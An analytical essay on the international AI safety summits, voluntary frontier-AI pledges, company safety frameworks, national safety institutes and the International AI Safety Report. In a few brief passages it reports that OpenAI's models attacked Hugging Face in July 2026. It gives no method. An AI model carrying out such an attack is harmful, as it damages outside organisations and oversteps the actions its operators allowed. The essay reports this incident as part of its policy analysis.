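While California was turning earlier promises into law, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made new ones. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review reports on their controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

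At first the commitment had no deadlines either. On 3 December the companies and Trump's AI task force agreed that internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators would be due by 31 December, and internal controls and compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls these deadlines binding, but nobody has announced what would happen to a company that missed one. The accord itself is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

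Part of this repeats an earlier promise with a new deadline. All six companies agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to safety when they signed the Seoul commitments. A company that still has no proper safety team now has until the end of 2026 to form one, and faces no penalty for the delay.

The rules on outside evaluators and board committees go further than the Seoul commitments. In Seoul, companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, but had to consider the results of independent evaluations only "as appropriate". The White House expects every signatory to have a partnership with an outside evaluator by a set date, and a board committee that reviews its controls. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the joint commitment in many ways a positive step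 towards self-regulation.

An evaluator still needs some way to make a company act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), she called for measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House that OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

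The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, adds less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promised outside testing, but only "where appropriate", the same escape clause as in the Seoul pledge. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the Call set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google and Meta had not signed. The alerts could be useful, since SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

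In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The ten principles commit developers to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. According to LaCasse, it is unclear whether they are binding in any sense. As reported, none of them is as easy to check as the Seoul promise to publish a framework.

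Of the three, only the Joint Commitment gives outsiders something definite to check, and they can do so within two months. The new pledges also don't apply to the six Seoul signatories that never published a framework, since none of them is among the reported signers.

### Would penalties have kept companies away?

The usual defence of voluntary pledges is that companies would refuse to sign anything with penalties. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI once opposed SB 53, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code suggests that some companies avoid even a voluntary text if it is backed by a regulator. A Seoul document with fines would probably have attracted fewer than 16 companies, and perhaps none from China.

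OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request is weaker evidence of support for regulation than it looks, because OpenAI made it a month after its models had attacked Hugging Face, when it had an obvious interest in appearing responsible. A large company can also absorb the cost of new rules more easily than its smaller rivals can. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that the request went against the assumption that companies always want less regulation.

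A law can bind a company without its agreement. Governments can collect voluntary promises first and legislate later, which is roughly what happened between Seoul and SB 53. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the Seoul commitments as an important step but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

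A more serious problem is that penalties may lead companies to promise less. SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a strict and specific framework carries more legal risk than a vague one. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had written down which safeguards a "high" rating required. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum requirements for thresholds and safeguards.

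The harm from losing some signatures also depends on whose they are. If penalties had deterred the six companies that published nothing, the public would have lost six unkept promises, though Chinese participation had some diplomatic value. Governments could also have imposed a much milder consequence than a fine. The UK Government could still add a column to its list of signatories showing which have published a framework, without any company's consent.

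## Did the summits cause these results?

The summits probably led several companies to publish safety frameworks sooner than they would have, and perhaps a few would not have published one without them. They did less to bring about the British and American safety institutes, because both governments had started that work before Bletchley. The clearest product of the summits is the International AI Safety Report, which governments agreed to support at Bletchley and has since appeared in two full editions.

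A signatory that keeps a pledge may only be doing what it had already planned. To say that a summit caused a result is to claim that, without the summit, the result would have been weaker, come later or not happened at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit, so the evidence is always indirect.

### Dates, comparisons and testimony

The order of events is the easiest evidence to check. If a company published its framework before anyone had proposed a summit, the summit didn't cause it. But preparations for a summit can lead companies to publish safety policies before it opens, as happened with Bletchley. In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, including how a company would manage risk as its models became more capable (UK Government, *Emerging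 processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). The companies published their answers on 27 October, five days before the summit (UK Government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, 2023).

Frameworks published after a summit were also not necessarily published because of it. Stelling and colleagues begin their study with the words "Following the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve AI companies published" frameworks, but three of the twelve had published theirs before the summit.

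Another approach is to compare companies that signed with companies that did not. But companies choose whether to sign, and those already inclined to do the work may be the most eager to sign. Wang and colleagues found that the earliest signatories of the White House commitments tended to score highest on them. Signing may have changed how those companies behaved, or the White House may have approached the best-prepared companies first.

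The third kind of evidence is what the people involved said about their reasons. This can be the most direct evidence, but people like to take credit. OpenAI's first framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, has several possible causes. OpenAI announced that October, in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, that it was working on such a policy. It mentioned its White House commitments and described an account of its safety work as one of its "contributions to the Summit". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic wrote that its own policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. Google DeepMind took about eight months. METR had introduced the idea of such policies earlier in 2023.

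All of these may have contributed. OpenAI announced its plan before the Bletchley summit opened, so nothing said at the meeting can explain it, though Donelan's request might. Without OpenAI's internal records, there is no way to tell how much each influence mattered.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies signing future pledges report, perhaps six months later, what they have done about each commitment and whether it differs from what they would have done anyway. These reports would still be self-assessments, but a company would have to name a decision it had changed. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to report on implementation, but not on what they would have done without the summit.

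### Other pressures on the same companies

The summits took place while several governments were already trying to influence the same small group of companies. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) says that the Seoul commitments built on the White House commitments and on the code of conduct from the Hiroshima process, an initiative of the G7 group of large democracies. Amazon's head of public policy, David Zapolsky, called the Seoul commitments in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort".

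The table below sets the main events beside the number of companies, out of the twelve with frameworks, that had published one by then.

| Date | Event | Frameworks public |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments; eight more follow in September | 0 |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework | 1 |
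| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI; the G7 issues its code of conduct | 1 |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework; Seoul summit | 3 |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | At least 3 |
| 10 February 2025 | Deadline set at Seoul; Paris summit opens | 12 by March, including xAI's draft |
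| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | 12 |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | 12 (December 2025) |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | – |

### What the dates show about the frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started writing frameworks before the Seoul summit. The influence ran mainly from the companies to the summit, since the Seoul commitments took inspiration from their frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. In its press release, the government asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices like the framework her company had adopted the year before.

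Any effect from Seoul should therefore show up among the other companies, and the dates suggest that it did. Nine more companies had a framework or a draft by March 2025. At least four of these documents date from February, the month of the deadline, though some of the others may have appeared well before then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no additional companies as of December 2025.

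This jump from three to twelve is the best evidence that the Seoul pledge mattered. The White House commitments don't easily explain it, because they were by then more than a year old and did not require a framework with thresholds. The French hosts also did little to encourage it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took part, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participating organisations had hastily arranged presentations on company frameworks in hotels around the city, outside the summit. Companies met the deadline even though the hosts had lost interest in it, which suggests that a specific promise with a date can have some effect without the hosts' support.

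Magic and Nvidia don't fit this explanation well. They signed three days before the deadline and had frameworks within weeks, so they had probably begun writing before they signed. They may have been preparing to join, or they may have signed because they already had something to publish.

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts twelve companies that "published or updated" frameworks in 2025. At least three of these were updates, so the summit year did not produce twelve new frameworks.

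### Would the law have produced them anyway?

California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a framework from January 2026, less than eleven months after the Paris deadline. Even without the summit, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would probably have had to publish one then, and perhaps Nvidia too. For these companies, the summit may have brought publication forward by no more than a year.

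The Seoul summit may have made a bigger difference for smaller developers. Cohere, G42 and Naver probably fall outside the law's main duties, so they are the most likely examples of companies that would have published nothing without the summit. Naver, which is South Korean, had an additional reason to be seen keeping its word because its own government co-hosted the summit.

No company published its first framework after March 2025, but this is weak evidence that a summit deadline works better than a law. Most of the companies that the laws cover had already published theirs, and the EU's code does not require companies to publish their frameworks in full. The laws have clearly affected later versions, such as the framework that xAI published just before SB 53 took effect.

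According to Anthropic, the frameworks' principles also helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code. Legislators could more easily require a practice that a dozen companies had adopted than one that only three had tried. If the Seoul summit helped to spread the practice, then without it SB 53 might have been weaker, passed later or not passed at all.

### Companies that signed and companies that did not

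All twelve companies on METR's list of those with published safety policies are among the 20 Seoul signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign, are not on it. At first sight, this looks like a strong result for the summit.

Chinese companies are a poor test, however, because the three that signed have published nothing either. Signing made no visible difference among these five companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which did not sign, has publicly done more on this subject, with its model framework, than the three companies that did.

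A better comparison starts with the 16 companies that made the White House commitments, since all of them had been under that particular pressure. Ten later signed at Seoul or joined afterwards. Apple, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI did not. Leaving out the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul gives these figures:

| White House companies without a framework before Seoul | Published one | Did not |
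|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments (7) | 5: Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | 2: IBM, Inflection |
| Did not sign (6) | 0 | 6 |

If signing made no difference and the five companies with frameworks were a random selection from the thirteen, all five would be signatories in only 21 of the 1,287 possible selections. That is a probability of about 1.6%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

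Selection is a much more likely explanation. Amazon and Meta develop large general-purpose models, while Palantir mainly builds software that uses other companies' models. A company without a frontier model has little reason to sign the Seoul commitments or write a framework, so signatories would be more likely to have frameworks even if signing had no effect. The calculation can't distinguish this from a real effect of signing.

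The result also depends heavily on one company. If Apple had published a framework, the probability of a split at least as favourable to the signatories would rise from 1.6% to about 8%. Apple may have had reasons for not publishing one that were unrelated to any summit.

Even this small sample shows that signing was neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to publish a safety framework. Anthropic published its framework before there was anything to sign. Inflection signed, and its co-founder Reid Hoffman said in the government's press release that "we look forward to discussing our safety framework" at the French summit, but the company never published one. To learn how many of the nine later frameworks would have appeared without the Seoul summit, researchers would need evidence from inside the companies, such as when each one assigned staff to write its framework and what reason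 it gave them.

### The British and American institutes

The British institute existed under another name before Bletchley. In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By 18 June, when the government announced Hogarth as chair, AI companies had already promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. The companies' main pledge on testing at Bletchley therefore partly repeated an earlier promise, this time to more governments and with more publicity.

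On the summit's second day, Donelan told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the taskforce was moving to "a more permanent structure as the AI Safety Institute". DSIT called the institute "an evolution" of the taskforce. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first team.

If Rishi Sunak had cancelled the summit in the autumn of 2023, Britain would very probably still have had a government team testing frontier models. But the summit may have helped that team last. The taskforce's work in its first months was partly preparation for Bletchley, and the meeting gave ministers a reason to turn the temporary taskforce into a permanent institute. DSIT planned to keep the institute's annual funding at the taskforce's 2024/25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.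 The institute survived the change of government in July 2024, which a taskforce closely associated with Sunak might not have done.

Sunak's interest in AI safety probably explains both the summit and the institute, so the two would tend to happen together even if neither caused the other.

The American institute's origins are even less tied to Bletchley. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities in Historic Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, published that day, says the order gave the department and NIST a large part of the work. The department announced the institute later that week. The department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) says the institute would support its responsibilities under the order, and that the institute's announcement "coincides with" the commerce secretary's attendance at Bletchley.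 A year later, the department listed setting up the institute among its work since the order, which again suggests that officials saw it as a domestic project.

The summit may still have influenced the timing and name of the American institute. Sunak had announced a British "AI Safety Institute" on 26 October, and the Americans chose the same name within a week. The shared name made it easier to present the two bodies as partners, which could have helped other countries see such institutes as a normal part of government. Without Bletchley, NIST would probably have done much the same testing in a unit with a different name.

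The summits deserve more credit for the international network of institutes, which had no predecessor and which leaders announced at Seoul. Some cooperation would still have happened without them. Shortly before Seoul, the British institute had announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Without the network, governments might have relied on bilateral agreements.

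### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have fully kept few of their Bletchley pledges, but one of them is the pledge to support a scientific report on frontier AI. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that countries agreed on 2 November to support the report and that DSIT had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing. The British institute published an interim version in May 2024, in time for Seoul. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, meeting the deadline ministers had added at Seoul. The second followed in February 2026, before New Delhi, although the original pledge was for a single report.

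The evidence that the Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report is unusually consistent. Bengio and colleagues trace the report's mandate to the summit, and its expert panel takes the form governments agreed there, with members nominated by countries. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Those countries include China, and the UK would have struggled to assemble such a group by writing to governments one at a time.

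The UN's own scientific panel on AI offers a rough comparison for what might have happened without Bletchley. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. If the UN's report is the nearest substitute, Bletchley gave governments a shared assessment about 26 months earlier, counting from the interim version. Without Bletchley, the UN might have reported sooner because no other report existed, or it might equally have reported later if its panel benefited from Bengio's experience with the first one.

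Still, the summit's share of the credit is debatable. The chair's summary calls the report "the UK's initiative", which the other countries welcomed. The British government commissioned it, and the British institute shares the work of its secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The UK could have paid for a report by Bengio without holding a summit. That report would have had the same authors and perhaps the same findings, but other governments could have ignored it more easily because it would have been a British report.

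That international backing has since weakened. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter post, reports that Bengio confirmed the United States had declined to back the second edition after supporting the first. The missing endorsement doesn't make the science worse, but it matters because most leading developers are American, and a shared assessment is most useful where governments can act on it.

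The second edition also covers less. The 2025 edition dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. The UN's preliminary report is broader, covering subjects such as human rights, child safety and the economy. The narrower focus is consistent with the Bletchley pledge, which was for a report on frontier AI, and may bring the series closer to what governments first agreed.

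It is much harder to establish whether the report has changed any decision. It contains no policy recommendations, so governments had no advice to follow or reject. At the Paris summit, two weeks after the first full edition was published, the organisers relegated discussion of it to "a back room", according to Ó hÉigeartaigh. But Peter Kyle cited it to Parliament that month when he set out the renamed British institute's remit. He might have chosen the same remit without the report, but it gave him an authority to point to that other governments had also endorsed.

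## What counts as a successful summit

New Delhi was the most successful AI summit by number of signatures, Paris by money announced, and Bletchley by pledges kept and contribution to shared scientific understanding. Seoul led on none of these measures but produced the most detailed pledge of the series. People who disagree about whether the summits worked often agree on the facts but judge them by different standards.

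### Eight standards and the people who use them

Supporters of a summit's host tend to judge its success by the number of signatures. Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article favourable to the Indian government, calls the declaration's 91 endorsements the summit's main achievement, and compares them with 29 for Bletchley, 11 for Seoul and 60 for Paris. Wide agreement may give a principle more weight, but signatures are easiest to collect when a declaration asks for very little. The totals also depend on which documents are counted, since the 11 for Seoul leave out the ministers' statement, which many more governments signed.

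Breadth is about who takes part as well as who signs. New Delhi was the first of the summits held in a developing country, and India opened it to the public. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000, in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), to the 600,000 that Alanoca and Okolo (2026) cite, compared with a couple of hundred participants at Bletchley. But people can attend without having any influence. Alanoca and Okolo describe criticism that the organisers physically excluded civil society, and Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* argues that groups outside government and business still have little say over the agenda. If breadth is the goal, the UN is also better at it. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à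 Genève* (2026).

Hosts also cite investment as a sign of success. India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges and another $20 billion in venture funding, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The argument for this standard is that a country with its own data centres and companies has more control over how it uses AI. But investment news can draw attention away from everything else at a summit. The AI Now Institute says that although public-interest AI was formally important in Paris, the news coverage people remembered was of President Macron boasting about French companies.

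Other observers care most about whether the United States and China take part, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, cares more about whether participants keep their pledges. After the New Delhi summit, it promised in *Building Momentum* to track the commitments from all four summits and report on their implementation.

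Shared scientific understanding was one of the UK's aims in hosting the first summit, at Bletchley. According to the UK government's record, participants agreed on the urgent need for an international consensus on what frontier AI can do and how dangerous it is. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that forums led by scientists can build trust between rival countries by making the subject less political.

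The lowest standard for success is that the summits keep happening. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, an unnamed governance expert said the most important thing about New Delhi was that it happened at all, and that governments would be grateful to have a forum ready if something went badly wrong in 2029. Transformer called this "a depressingly low bar".

The eighth standard, reducing risk, matters most for safety, but nobody can measure it. AI is probably more dangerous now than in 2023 because models are much more capable, but the summits could have made it less dangerous than it would have been without them.

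### How the ranking changes

The table compares the four summits on five of these standards. The ranks for signatures and investment follow from the figures, while those for pledges and science are judgements.

| Standard | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the main declaration | 29 (third) | 11 (fourth) | 60 (second) | 91 (first) |
| US and China | Both signed (joint first) | Only the US signed (joint third) | Only China signed (joint third) | Both endorsed (joint first) |
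| Pledges kept | Institute and scientific report delivered; early testing came late (first) | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks; network founded; no shared thresholds (second or third) | Energy observatory and public-interest platform launched; little else to check (second or third) | Main deadline is in 2027 (too early) |
| Shared science | Governments agreed to support the report (first) | Interim edition ready (second) | First full edition ready but sidelined (fourth) | Second edition presented, without US backing (third) |
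| Investment announced | No comparable total (joint third) | No comparable total (joint third) | €309 billion, including an EU-wide target (first) | About $270 billion (second) |

Even the ranks based on figures can change. Without the EU's €200 billion target, Paris drops to €109 billion and New Delhi overtakes it.

The line on the US and China counts all signatures equally, which makes New Delhi look more successful than it was. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). The US endorsed the declaration anyway, probably because it was voluntary and required almost nothing. Brookings is more hopeful and sees the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules.

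### GovAI's three tests for Paris

GovAI set out its criteria before the Paris summit, so it could not adjust them to fit the result. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote that success would depend on securing the future of the series, getting senior American and Chinese engagement, and showing progress on earlier safety commitments.

The summit series has survived. India announced in Paris that it would host the next summit, and governments have since named hosts through 2028. Geneva will host the 2027 summit on 21 and 22 June, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out its aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

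Dennis and colleagues wanted the summits not only to continue but to have a clear focus, preferably on the safety of advanced AI, and a regular schedule. They thought the existing gap of six to nine months between summits might suit the speed of AI progress. The gap grew to a year before New Delhi and will be 16 months before Geneva. The summits since Seoul have also covered more subjects.

The Paris summit had mixed results in engaging the US and China. China signed the statement after staying out of the Seoul Declaration. The US sent Vice President JD Vance, but he said he was not there to talk about AI safety, and his government refused to sign.

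In New Delhi the United States and China both endorsed the declaration but sent less senior delegations. Kratsios led the American delegation, and a vice-minister led the Chinese one, which was smaller than in Paris. Perrigo described China as "all but absent". IAPS suggests this may have been partly because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday.

Companies and scientists made more progress on earlier commitments than the Paris programme showed. Most of the original Seoul signatories had published frameworks or drafts by March 2025, and Bengio's report was ready on time. Dennis and colleagues wanted participants to present this progress at the summit, so that companies would face regular public scrutiny. But the programme left the frameworks out, and the official statement merely "noted" the voluntary commitments on safety. eTrade for all, which considers Paris a success,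 describes that wording as diplomatic language just short of ignoring them.

GovAI also hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments. Two did, but neither has published a framework. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the measure is signatures or kept pledges.

Overall, the Paris summit passed the test of survival, partly passed the one on the US and China, and failed the test of becoming a place where companies answer for their promises. GovAI had a stake in that last test because it had co-hosted a conference on the commitments with the British institute three months earlier.

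### What the series is for

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), by a group based at the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford, gave the fullest account of the series' purpose. It argued that the summits should focus on governing the most capable AI systems, because no other international forum is devoted to them. It attributed the series' early success to this focus, to regular meetings without a formal organisation, and to the summits' ability to make governments and companies act.

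They thought opening a summit to every country would give it more legitimacy but make specific agreements harder to reach, so they proposed dividing it in two. A core group of perhaps 15 countries and the EU, along with leading AI companies, would work on advanced AI. A much larger group would discuss how AI could serve the public. A small permanent staff would preserve knowledge between summits, and technical meetings would review progress on earlier pledges.

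This would give hosts less control, which could make them less willing to put time and prestige into a summit. A prime minister who can shape a summit may also win promises that a committee could not. But that control lets a new host drop its predecessor's priorities, as France did.

Eighteen months later, little of the proposed structure existed. In an update, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcomed the wider participation but said that informal arrangements and host-set agendas still limited the summits' long-term effect on policy.

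Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reached a different conclusion in an article for RUSI after the Paris summit. He wrote that Bletchley had aimed to build scientific consensus on risks, give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and prepare for international cooperation. He said the Paris organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. He advised against trying to bring safety back at the next summit, because he expected that combining it with economic growth and social inclusion would produce weak results on all three. He argued that safety needed its own meetings.

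The Paris summit supports his view over the Oxford group's, because safety was officially on the programme, within a track on trust, and still got little attention. But a separate core group with its own agenda, as the Oxford group proposed, might have kept more attention on it.

Macron tried a smaller format in November 2026. About 50 people took part in the talks behind the Paris Call, in person or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Macron said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. With fewer participants, the meeting was more focused than the Paris and New Delhi summits, but the US and China did not sign the Call.

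### The host's aims or an outside standard

The New Delhi summit went well by its host's standards. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called it "a grand success on many fronts" before the declaration was public. Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, told Transformer that India had three goals: to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation, to present India as a provider of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. Hosting a huge event achieved the first two almost automatically, but there is less to show for the third, since the declaration only took note of a charter on access.

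If a summit only has to meet its host's aims to count as a success, the host can choose aims it is sure to meet. An outside standard avoids this, but someone has to choose it. GovAI and the Oxford group favour advanced AI safety as the standard, but four of GovAI's five authors also worked on the first Oxford memo, so their agreement is not independent support. Many developing countries are more concerned about getting access to AI at all. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not included enough expertise from such countries.

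It is fairest to hold each host to what its government has already agreed to. South Korea, France, India and Switzerland were all at Bletchley and agreed to its declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They were free to add subjects, and it makes sense to judge those additions by the host's own aims. But adding subjects doesn't cancel the earlier pledges, so it is also fair to ask what each host did to check them.

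### How long to wait

The verdict on Bletchley depends heavily on when it is made. Someone reviewing Britain's access to unreleased models could have called the pledge broken in April 2024, kept in July 2026, broken again that September and kept again by mid-October.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and has attended all four summits, argues for patience. In *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he points to the eradication of smallpox, the cut in the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,000, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer. Each took many meetings that seemed to achieve little at the time.

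Governments may not have that much time with AI. In New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental tasks, could arrive within five years. If he is right, a process that takes 20 years to produce strong safeguards will be far too slow. Chatham House also warns that a global AI crisis may come before governments have built effective international governance.

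A pledge with a deadline should be judged at the deadline and again at each later summit. The first check shows whether the signatory kept the pledge on time. Later checks show whether it delivered late or stopped honouring the pledge after meeting it.

### A modest pledge kept or an ambitious one broken

Judging summits only by the share of companies that keep their pledges would reward governments for asking for less. If all 13 companies that signed in New Delhi publish their usage statistics by the Geneva summit, their success rate will be 100%, while 60% of the Seoul signatories have published a safety framework. Seoul would still have done more for safety, because the public can learn more about how companies handle severe risks from those twelve frameworks than from any number of usage statistics.

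But an ambitious pledge can do harm if people rely on it. A government might delay a law because companies have promised to pause dangerous work, and then find that the companies have weakened the promise. If they had promised only to publish test results, the government would have known that it still needed the law.

Dennis and colleagues warned that asking for too much too quickly could drive participants away, and suggested that locking in existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them. That was sensible advice for Paris, with a new American administration in office, but it works only if later summits check the old commitments. Otherwise, modest new pledges replace ambitious old ones, as the companies' pledges in New Delhi did.

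### Contacts that nobody can observe

Some of a summit's value may lie in private conversations. An official who has met a company's safety chief may get a quicker answer in an emergency. Velasco and colleagues say the early summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies. This is plausible, because a public deadline gives such a team an argument for more staff. But outsiders can't check this claim, and organisers could make it even about a summit that achieved nothing.

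Researchers could look for traces of these contacts by asking officials who they called during an incident and where they had met them, or by asking companies whether a summit had changed a budget or a launch date.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tested the argument that governments need a forum ready for a crisis. The next summit was 11 months away, and French President Emmanuel Macron gathered leaders and companies outside the series that November. Hosting the 2025 summit may have given him useful contacts, though he could probably have reached the heads of AI companies without them. For the series to help in an emergency, someone would need the authority to call a meeting between summits.

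### The best case against the series, and for it

Critics have a good case that the big summits are now the wrong place to work on safety. Chatham House calls New Delhi too crowded, with too many agendas, and thinks small expert or regional meetings are more likely to produce solutions, which they can later take to larger gatherings. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, goes further in *What AI Summits Are For*, arguing that the US and China will govern the technology at home and resist outside attempts to control it. He therefore thinks other countries should use summits to work on their national strategies and make deals. On this view, another declaration is harmful if it lets leaders look active while they put off decisions at home.

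Cuéllar answers critics by asking "compared to what?" He accepts that governments still can't be confident that developers test every dangerous model before release, but points out that several countries now have safety institutes, leading companies have plans for managing risk, and California and New York have transparency laws. Not all of this is due to the summits. His historical examples are also all successes, so they don't show how often patient diplomacy fails. Velasco and colleagues also cite the Montreal Protocol, but they attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope, which the AI summits have lost.

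The defenders' best argument is that the series includes China. According to Dennis and colleagues, it is the only international AI forum apart from the UN where China considers itself a founding member. China's absence from the Paris Call suggests that a smaller group might not be a substitute. The series is also cheap to continue. Switzerland expects to spend about six million francs on the Geneva summit, which China and the United States may both attend.

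The greater drawback is that summits take up the attention of leaders and their staff. If planning a trade fair takes time that officials would otherwise spend on safety, the critics are right to want a change. But Macron held a small safety meeting between two large summits, so governments don't have to end the series to do more focused work.
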